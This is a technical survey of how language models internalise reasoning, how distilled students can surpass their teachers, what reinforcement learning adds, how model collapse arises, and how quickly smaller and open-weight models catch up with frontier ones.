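To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a model first learns to write "48 + 360" and then "408". Once it can do this, the researchers delete the first token of the working from the training examples and continue training. They then delete the next token, and so on until only the answer is left. At each stage, the model has to do only slightly more of the calculation internally.

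The sudden changes made training unstable at first. Deng and colleagues fixed this by resetting the optimizer's running statistics after each deletion and by occasionally deleting a few extra tokens early to prepare the model for the next stage.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The multiplication results are for GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters.

| Task | Working written out | Trained on answers only | Working removed gradually |
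|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5-digit multiplication | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 9-digit multiplication | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 28 | 31 |

Writing out the steps of a 9-digit multiplication takes 246 tokens, and the model that answered without them was 11 times faster. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) described an earlier method, which trained a model to predict a teacher's internal states as the teacher worked through a problem. That model solved only 10% of the 5-digit multiplications.

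School mathematics was harder to do without written steps. Mistral scored 17 points lower than when it wrote them out, and Phi-3 scored 43 points lower. These results also suggest that a shortage of examples partly caused Yu and colleagues' failure on GSM8K. Deng and colleagues had 378,000 training problems, and Mistral reached 38% when trained on answers alone, compared with 7% for the much larger Llama model trained on 7,461. Gradually removing the steps during training added another 13 points. However, the base models differ, and many of the answers in Yu and colleagues' training data were wrong.

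GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to do 11-digit multiplication without writing out any intermediate steps. When it skipped only some of the steps, it still solved over 70% of the problems, four times as fast as when it wrote out every step. A developer can therefore shorten a model's reasoning trace even when the model would fail without one.

### How much reasoning fits into one pass

Part of the difficulty is that a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, including those for earlier tokens, but not from the layers above. A model with 100 layers therefore has 100 layers of sequential computation to produce an immediate answer, however long the question is.

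Writing removes this limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can build on it. A trace of 1,000 tokens allows a chain of computation up to 100,000 layers long. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure how much sequential computation a model can do without writing, based on the longest chain that does not pass through something people can interpret, such as written text.

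A calculation that looks long may still fit into one pass if its parts can run in parallel. Take the task of deciding whether a list of eight digits, 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, contains an odd or even number of 1s. Going through the list one digit at a time takes seven steps. A faster way is to compare the digits in pairs, writing 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ:

- after one round, the list is 1 0 1 0;
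- after two rounds, it is 1 1;
- after three rounds, it is 0, which means the number of 1s is even.

Combining 1,024 digits takes 1,023 steps one at a time, but only ten rounds in pairs. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a model can learn to combine the digits without writing out the steps. The training removes the written steps in growing batches that follow the rounds, and replaces them with blank tokens, which give the model extra places to work in parallel.

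Other calculations have no known parallel version. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only known way to apply it 1,000 times in a row is one application at a time. Each application takes at least one layer, so training could not make a 100-layer model complete all 1,000 in a single pass unless it had memorised the answer.

Many useful tasks fall between these two cases, because a model can often recognise a good answer without doing the full calculation. The chess network has learned which features of a position usually lead to a win, so it can evaluate a position without repeating Stockfish's search. This works except where the outcome depends on an exact sequence of moves.

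More layers don't always help. Ruoss and colleagues compared chess networks with equal numbers of parameters and found that the puzzle score rose from 55% with 2 layers to 81% with 16, then fell to 80% with 32. A developer can also loosen the limit by changing the design, as Huang and colleagues did with looped and recurrent students.

### What current models solve without writing

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured how much mathematics recent models can do in a single pass. He collected 907 fairly easy competition problems and had each model answer with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% this way and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Without that reasoning, the earlier models Opus 4 and Haiku 3 solved 37% and 10%.

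Memorised answers could inflate such scores. On several well-known problem collections, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of the problems right without reasoning, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty. Greenblatt took this as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training, so he left those collections out.

Extra text with no new information also improved the results. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem, or repeated the problem five times, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. The extra tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Older models gained nothing from them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported no benefit for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so the benefit may not extend much beyond it.

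Sequential steps are harder, as Greenblatt found in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. One question asks for the motto of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium. The model has to recall that selenium's atomic number is 34, that Kansas was the 34th state, and what the Kansas motto is. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions. With four steps, every model he tested was at or near chance.

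The difficulty depends on where the facts come from as well as on the number of steps. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Recalling a fact from the weights therefore seems to use much more of a model's depth than looking it up in the prompt.

GPT-6 Astra can do considerably more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) tested it on 37 sets of tasks without letting it write out any reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

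| Task | Correct without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Computing hashes | 20% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 15% |

Astra's immediate answers on GPQA Diamond now score higher than the 71.5% that DeepSeek-R1 reached in January 2025 after writing long reasoning traces. The competition problems appear to come mostly from Greenblatt's collection, on which Opus 4.5 scored 45%. Adding 500 filler tokens raised Astra's score on these problems by another 12 points. Astra's low scores on sudoku, KenKen and hashing fit the argument about depth, because these tasks require long chains of steps that depend on earlier ones.

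The researchers also estimated Astra's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that Astra completes half the time. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and they think the true figure lies between 8 minutes and an hour.

This estimate is rough. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, leaving too few hard tasks to find its limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. On the short-answer tasks, this reduced the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. Horizons for individual task sets ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. Human working time is also a poor measure of sequential depth, since a person may need half an hour for work that a model can do in parallel or partly from memory.

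These tests show that immediate answers have improved quickly, but not why. Newer models may have more layers or parameters, and may also have been trained more on the results of long reasoning. If a larger model gives the immediate answer, each token costs more, which offsets some of the saving from writing fewer tokens.

### Problems that come up only once

Research mixes recurring tasks with problems that nobody has solved before, and amortization suits the recurring tasks. Suppose 10,000 automated researchers each make 200 judgements a day about whether an experiment's results look like a bug. That is 2 million judgements a day, so a fast judge trained for this task would reach the break-even point of 67,000 from the earlier example in under an hour. Writing standard code, reading logs and recognising a familiar type of problem are similar cases.

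Amortization saves nothing on a problem that comes up only once, because the slow process has to run to produce the training example, and by then the answer is known. Jones's explanation of the exchange rate applies here too, since search needs to solve only the case in front of it, while training is useful because it improves performance on many similar cases. A model can still handle a new problem faster if the problem resembles old ones. But some slow work can't go into the weights in advance, such as finding the result of an experiment nobody has run.

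The share of new work therefore limits the total saving. Suppose an automated researcher uses 60% of its tokens on recurring work and 40% on new problems. If amortization cuts the recurring part by 90%, total use falls to 46% of its original level, so the same budget supports 2.2 times as many copies. Even if the recurring work became free, that figure would rise only to 2.5.

The share can change. Once an expensive search has found a new method, later models can learn it from the results and use it routinely. The slow process can then be applied to harder problems, as in expert iteration. This helps explain why researchers dispute whether the high cost of running frontier models persists. Fields that change quickly benefit less, because a fast judge trained on last year's experiments has to break even before those experiments become outdated. The loop also depends on recognising good results,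 and a research idea may take weeks to test, while a chess program can evaluate a move in milliseconds. Many attempts by a cheaper model can sometimes replace a stronger one, but this also requires a way to tell which attempt succeeded.

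## Whether a student can do better than its teacher

Some students beat their teachers. Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4, on science and mathematics questions, and some of the larger students in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments had lower error than the models they learned from. Each known exception breaks an assumption of a simple argument that implies a student cannot beat its teacher.

### The argument for a ceiling

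A student that gives every answer the same probability as its teacher does will get the same average score on any test. A student trained on a random mixture of several teachers' answers learns the average of their probabilities, so two teachers that score 50% and 70% produce a student that scores 60%. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a student can't beat its best teacher, even with unlimited training data.

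The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that anything computed from the teacher's outputs alone contains no more information about the world than those outputs do. If nothing in a teacher's text depends on how an experiment turned out, a student can't learn the result by training on that text.

This limits knowledge more strictly than skill. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so a program can improve by calculation alone, as when a network learns from its own search.

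| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The student samples from the probabilities it learned | It picks its most probable answer, which removes random mistakes |
| The student copies the plain average of its teachers | It learns each subject from the teacher who knows it best |
| The student trains on everything the teacher writes | A verifier removes the wrong answers |
| The student knows only what the teacher taught it | It already learned a lot in pretraining |
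| Training ends with the teacher's outputs | Reinforcement learning continues with a verifier |

### Averaging out random mistakes

Suppose a teacher answers each question many times, and a student learns how often it gives each answer.

| Teacher's mistakes | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Student that samples | Student that picks its most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 15% | 60% | 100% |
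| Habitual | 30% | 50% | 30% | 0% |

If 80% of the questions are of the first kind, the teacher scores 54% and a student that always picks its most probable answer scores 80%. The student does worse than the teacher on the other 20%, because it repeats the teacher's usual mistake every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training chess models of 50 million parameters on human games, leaving out players above a certain rating. When they set the temperature close to 0, so that the model nearly always played its most probable move, models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players. The researchers suggest that stronger players' mistakes vary less, and they found less variety in the third model's training games. Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of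 positions, which fits the idea that it removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues caution that the effect is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

This exception matters less when the teacher is an AI model. A developer can also run the teacher at a low temperature, or take its most common answer from many attempts. The student may then only match what the teacher could already do with different settings, though it does so without the extra attempts.

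### Combining teachers with different strengths

Suppose two teachers take a test, half history and half chemistry, with ten possible answers to each question. One knows all the history and guesses at the chemistry, and the other does the reverse, so both score 55%. In their combined answers, the right answer to every question appears 55% of the time and each wrong one 5%, so a student trained on them that picks its most probable answer gets every question right. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*.

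The example works because the ignorant teacher guesses at random. If the historian always gave the same wrong answer in chemistry, the right and wrong answers would be tied. Developers who merge specialists avoid this problem by sending each prompt to the specialist in that field. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the merged student did slightly worse on average than the specialists in their own fields, but it covered a wider range of fields than any one of them.

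### Checking the teacher's answers

A verifier adds information about which of the teacher's answers are right, so the student can train on only those. This can help even a student stronger than its teacher, as Bansal and colleagues found when they trained a large model on a smaller one's checked solutions. But a verifier can't supply a solution the teacher never writes.

### When the student already knows more

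In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels from weaker ones. They found that the strong models "consistently perform better than their weak supervisors" and called this weak-to-strong generalization. Their motive was safety, since people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

A likely explanation is that the strong student has already learned the relevant concept in pretraining, such as what makes a reply harmful, and the weak labels mainly indicate which concept to use. Random errors in the labels don't fit any simple pattern, so the student tends to ignore them. But if the supervisor consistently rates longer replies higher, the student can learn to do that too.

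Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simplified mathematical version. The student is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and pretraining sets where it starts. If it starts close enough to the true direction, then apart from a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows,

expected squared distance from the truth ≤ r × starting limit + (1 − r) × (sampling noise + 2φ² / μ²)

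Here r starts at 1 and shrinks as training continues, φ bounds the supervisor's systematic bias, and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. The student improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias. A student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing from the same amount of data, even with perfect labels.

Yao and colleagues then tested 471 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The students learned from supervisors of about 1 billion parameters, which labelled which replies were more helpful or harmless. Students made from roughly the first 15 of the 154 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Students from later checkpoints did beat it, and then performance levelled off. In simulations, very long training on the weak labels pushed the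 student's error back towards the supervisor's, much as Busbridge and colleagues saw in pretraining. The language-model tests covered only judgements between replies, so they provide little evidence about long mathematical or programming tasks.

### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Copying a weaker model can drag a strong student down. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, avoid this by using two weak models and teaching the student only the difference between them. For example, they take a small model before and after reinforcement learning and build an artificial teacher:

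teacher(v) = base(v) × ( after(v) / before(v) )^α

Here v is a possible next token, base(v) is the probability that the student's original version gives it, and α controls how strongly the difference counts. The software rescales the results to add up to 1. The rest is ordinary on-policy distillation. With α set to 1, the calculation might look like this:

| Next word | Small model before | Small model after | Large student's base | Artificial teacher |
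|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| expand | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| guess | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The artificial teacher has learned to avoid guessing, but it keeps some of the larger model's own preference for "expand".

Yu and colleagues used small models with 4 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion, all from the Qwen3 family. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests and three programming tests.

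| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, before reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| 8 billion, before distillation | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned on the small model's text | 45.7 | 59.7 |
| 8 billion, ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| 8 billion, artificial teacher | 51.8 | 60.9 |

Only the student with the artificial teacher beat the small expert at mathematics, and no student beat it at programming. The main comparison doesn't include an 8-billion-parameter model trained directly with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of such training the method achieves. Scoring each token requires running the student's base and both small models, which by the 2N rule takes four times as much computation as scoring with the small expert alone.

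The student's own knowledge helped even without the artificial teacher. On GPQA Diamond, which was outside the training material, the student scored 54.4% after ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics, above the small expert's 51.8%. With the artificial teacher, the student scored 56.5%.

Yu and colleagues also built a teacher from two models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Both models were weaker than the student, but the student's mathematics score still rose from 17.0 to 23.0 and its programming score from 57.6 to 58.8. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar method that transfers the change that reinforcement learning makes to a weak model.

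### A model that teaches itself

A model can also be its own teacher if one copy gets extra information. For example, one copy reads the question and a worked solution, then scores the tokens that another copy wrote without seeing the solution. The new information comes from the added material, and training teaches the model to answer without it. Yu and colleagues cite several 2026 papers on this approach, including *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Armandpour and colleagues found that such a copy was the best teacher on reading questions for the smaller of their student models.

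A teacher that has seen the answer may favour it without showing how to find it. Yu and colleagues tried to limit this by comparing a 4-billion-parameter model given a correct hint with the same model given a wrong one. The method raised the 8-billion-parameter student's score by only 1.4 points in mathematics and 1.1 in programming. The final answer accounted for 16.4% of the 1% of tokens that the hints strengthened most, compared with 3.8% of all tokens, so part of the training signal pushed the student towards the answer itself.

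### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning after distillation gives a student feedback that does not come from its teacher. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the student to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, who gave models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

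pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but fewer when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

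By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts they were given. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They also tested DeepCoder-14B, which other developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to another of R1's students. On programming problems, it followed the same pattern as the models that had no teacher.

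*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) disputes part of this. It argues that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve by adding knowledge the base model lacked, rather than by teaching it new patterns of reasoning.

On this view, a student could beat its teacher on a single attempt without solving any problem that the teacher can't. That would still be useful in work where nobody can check many attempts. Where a verifier can check them, the base model's wider range may be more useful.

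Later work found the same narrowing elsewhere. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model solved 29 school mathematics problems after brief training that it had got wrong before, but the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts before training. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents. The table shows the results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which made 128 attempts at each task in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

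| Model | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| After later training | 26.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |

Later training made the model dependable on a quarter of the tasks but more than tripled the share it never solved. Across 14 pairs of models and three benchmarks, later training reduced the benefit of repeated attempts in 36 of 42 cases. This training included more than reinforcement learning. In the main comparison, Oh and colleagues turned off the trained models' extended reasoning.

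### The replies and where the dispute stands

A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is already almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it narrows the model's output to the solutions it already produces most often. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, the average single-attempt score on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

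Chen and colleagues also found that the trained model solved some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a new ability. The team invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so no model could have seen solutions in it. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test problems in one family within 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. The team therefore first rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about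 450 steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. In other experiments, models learned harder versions of known tasks and combinations of them, but still struggled when a task needed a different kind of solution.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in chess models. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened good moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

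Evidence on combining skills is mixed too. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two operations separately learned through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that this worked in its experiments only if the model had first trained on some combined examples.

A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, called the debate unresolved and said the outcome depends heavily on how close the task is to what the base model can already do. In November, Qu proposed a way to predict the outcome from the model's starting abilities:

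- If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning makes success more frequent.
- If it can do every step but almost never completes a solution, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them, provided that some full solutions turn up or the training rewards partial progress.
- If it can't do one of the steps, it probably needs distillation or other training first.

Qu's experiments used three small models and artificial tasks, but this account fits most of the conflicting results. It also suggests why a developer might use both methods. Distillation trains a student until it sometimes succeeds, and reinforcement learning can then take it past its teacher.

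### When training on model output goes wrong

A developer might repeat distillation indefinitely by using each student as the next teacher. Without new information, this can lead to model collapse, in which each generation is less varied or less accurate than the one before.

Some knowledge disappears by chance. Suppose a rare fact appears in one of every million documents a model generates, and the next model trains on a million of those documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If the next model doesn't learn it, later models can't recover it from model output alone.

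Less common answers disappear faster when models favour probable ones. Suppose people give one acceptable answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Each model generates text at a temperature of 0.5, and the next model trains on that text. The table shows how often the less common answer appears in the training text, with and without fresh human text.

| Generation | Model text only | Half model text, half fresh human text |
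|---|---|---|
| Original text | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 31% | 35% |
| 2 | 16% | 32% |
| 3 | 4% | 29% |
| Long run | 0% | 25% |

The low temperature that let the chess models surpass the players they learned from would eliminate every alternative to the most common move over repeated rounds. In this case, fresh text stops the decline but doesn't fully restore the original balance.

Mistakes can also accumulate. If each generation gets 2% of its predecessor's correct answers wrong and never corrects a mistake, 67% of the answers are still right after 20 generations. A verifier that catches 90% of wrong answers would keep their share of the training text at about 0.2%.

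A verifier protects accuracy better than variety. Reinforcement learning uses a verifier at every step, yet it narrowed the range of problems many models could solve. Developers therefore also need a source of variety, such as fresh human text, new problems, or the thousands of selected topics Microsoft used for phi-1.5.

### Last year's teacher and this year's larger model

A small model can beat last year's large one and still trail a large model trained with the same new methods. Suppose last year's large model, the small model's teacher, scores 60% on a test. If a better training method raises the score to 70% for this year's small model and 85% for this year's large one, the small model beats its old teacher but is 15 points behind the new frontier.

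Yu and colleagues' mathematics results show a mild version of this. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.8, compared with 17.0 for the untrained model twice its size. The larger model scored 51.8 after acquiring the same skill. The pattern didn't hold for programming, where the smaller model stayed slightly ahead.

The larger model may also gain more from a new method. Shen and colleagues trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters and found that lower error in pretraining predicted a higher score after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had trained on more text also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics as its pretraining grew from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Large models usually have lower pretraining error than small ones, so an improvement in reinforcement learning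 could raise both models' scores and still leave the larger one ahead.

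## How fast cheaper models catch up with the frontier

Small models regularly match the large models of a year or so earlier. Published estimates of the speed range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 900 a year, partly because researchers measure three different things.

| Measure | Definition | What it shows about compression |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters for a fixed score | Size of the smallest model that reaches a given test score | The most direct evidence, because it concerns model size alone |
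| Price of a fixed score | Lowest cost of running a test at that score | Mixes smaller models with cheaper chips, better serving software, lower profit margins and shorter answers |
| Open-weight lag | Time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it | Very little, because many open-weight models are large |

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can be large. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 is larger still. When a model of that size matches a closed model, which runs only as an online service, another developer has learned how to reach that level of capability, but the capability may still not fit into a small model.

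### Parameters needed for a fixed score

The best-known estimate of the first kind is the "densing law". Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025) explains the method. The team plotted scores against size for a set of reference models, then used the plot to estimate how large a reference model would need to be to match another model's score. They divided that size by the other model's actual size to get its capability density. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

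"Densing Law of LLMs" found that the highest capability per parameter among 51 open models doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 10.8 a year, so a score that took 70 billion parameters would take 6.5 billion a year later. The paper credits better architecture, training algorithms and data. The trend describes the best model at each date on popular tests, and it does not hold for knowledge of rare facts.

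*Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, measures how far the lag behind the frontier extends for models that fit on one high-end gaming card, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters if the weights are stored at 4 bits and the context is 8,000 tokens. The best models within that limit trailed the frontier by 6 to 7 months on GPQA Diamond and two other test-based measures. The lag was 12 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

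Those lags depend on the short context. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens per answer, which by Epoch AI's memory estimates would cut the limit on model size to about 25 billion parameters. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the highest score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

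| Model | Date | Active parameters | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Not published | Not published | 144.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 22 billion | 235 billion | 145.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Not published | Not published | 144.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 3 billion | 35 billion | 144.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not published | Not published | 166 |

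Qwen 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched Claude Opus 4.1 in under seven months. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the same level in March 2025, so Qwen 3.5 Flash was 11 months behind the frontier. It also came within a point of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released seven months earlier, with about a seventh of the parameters, whether counting total or active parameters. That is a larger reduction than the densing law predicts, which is to a quarter of the parameters over that period.

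One pair of models is weak evidence for how fast cheaper models catch up, and the uncertainty range for Qwen 3.5 Flash (141.0 to 151.4) covers about nine months of frontier progress. But the pair does show that models with a few billion active parameters were still catching up quickly in 2026.

### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, by taking the best open model that day and finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

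*How far behind are open models* (2026) measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a benchmark score threshold to when an open model does. It covers 17 benchmarks, with thresholds usually set every 5 percentage points. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects its work on the subject, includes two later results.

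| Measurement | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 |
| Same data, open model's score must be higher | Capabilities Index | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack, best open model | Almost 7 |
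| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The most often quoted figure, four months, is near the bottom of the range because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of simulated resamplings of the data. The average score gap was 8 points, and the frontier takes about seven months to rise by that much.

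Open models lag almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see, as on public ones. This suggests that their developers tune them for public tests or fail to keep the test questions out of the training data. Some of the difference could be an artefact, because researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Several of the "private" benchmarks are also only partly private. But the lag is also about seven months on AISI's long attacks and the furniture test, which suggests that four months is too low an estimate for unfamiliar work.

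If tuning inflates the scores of every generation of small models equally, the true lag is longer than it appears, but the measured rate of progress is unaffected. A trend such as the densing law overstates progress only if tuning inflates scores more now than it used to.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview in the reasoning era. In the current era of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that the time halves with each era.

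Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and 6 months is about 70% of 8.5, not half. *How far behind are open models* reports that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. But AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 in hacking, so the gap there has narrowed.

All these lags are measured from a model's public release, but companies finish training earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Closed companies also keep some of their strongest models private, so those models don't appear in the comparisons.

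Matching a level of capability also takes much less training compute than reaching it first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls once someone has reached it. One way of averaging the data gives a factor of 60 a year, and another gives 16. The author expects a factor of about 20 for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

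Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways for a developer with little compute to become more efficient. The developer can invent better methods than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on text from their models. Only the first offers a chance of overtaking the rivals. The other two mainly help the developer catch up, which is consistent with a persistent lag.

### The price of a fixed score

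The price of a given score has fallen quickly too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any company charged for them. They then fitted

log(price of running the test) = a + b × (transformed score) + c × time

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The main results cover only models that offered the best score for their price when they appeared. Prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on AIME.

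To separate the causes, they repeated the calculation with open-weight models alone. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then divided the result by the yearly fall in the price of computing hardware. The table shows the resulting breakdown.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
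| Faster fall for all models than for open ones, probably competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder, which they call algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The remainder is the "3 times a year" that other authors often quote. It includes everything except hardware and competition, such as distillation, better data and mixtures of experts.

The GPQA figure is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model rather than only the best value at each date, they found no fall after adjusting for hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten across sources.

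Epoch AI's earlier analysis found much faster price declines, from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the test and the score. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues offer three reasons for the difference. They included several times as many models, priced whole tests instead of single tokens, and left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

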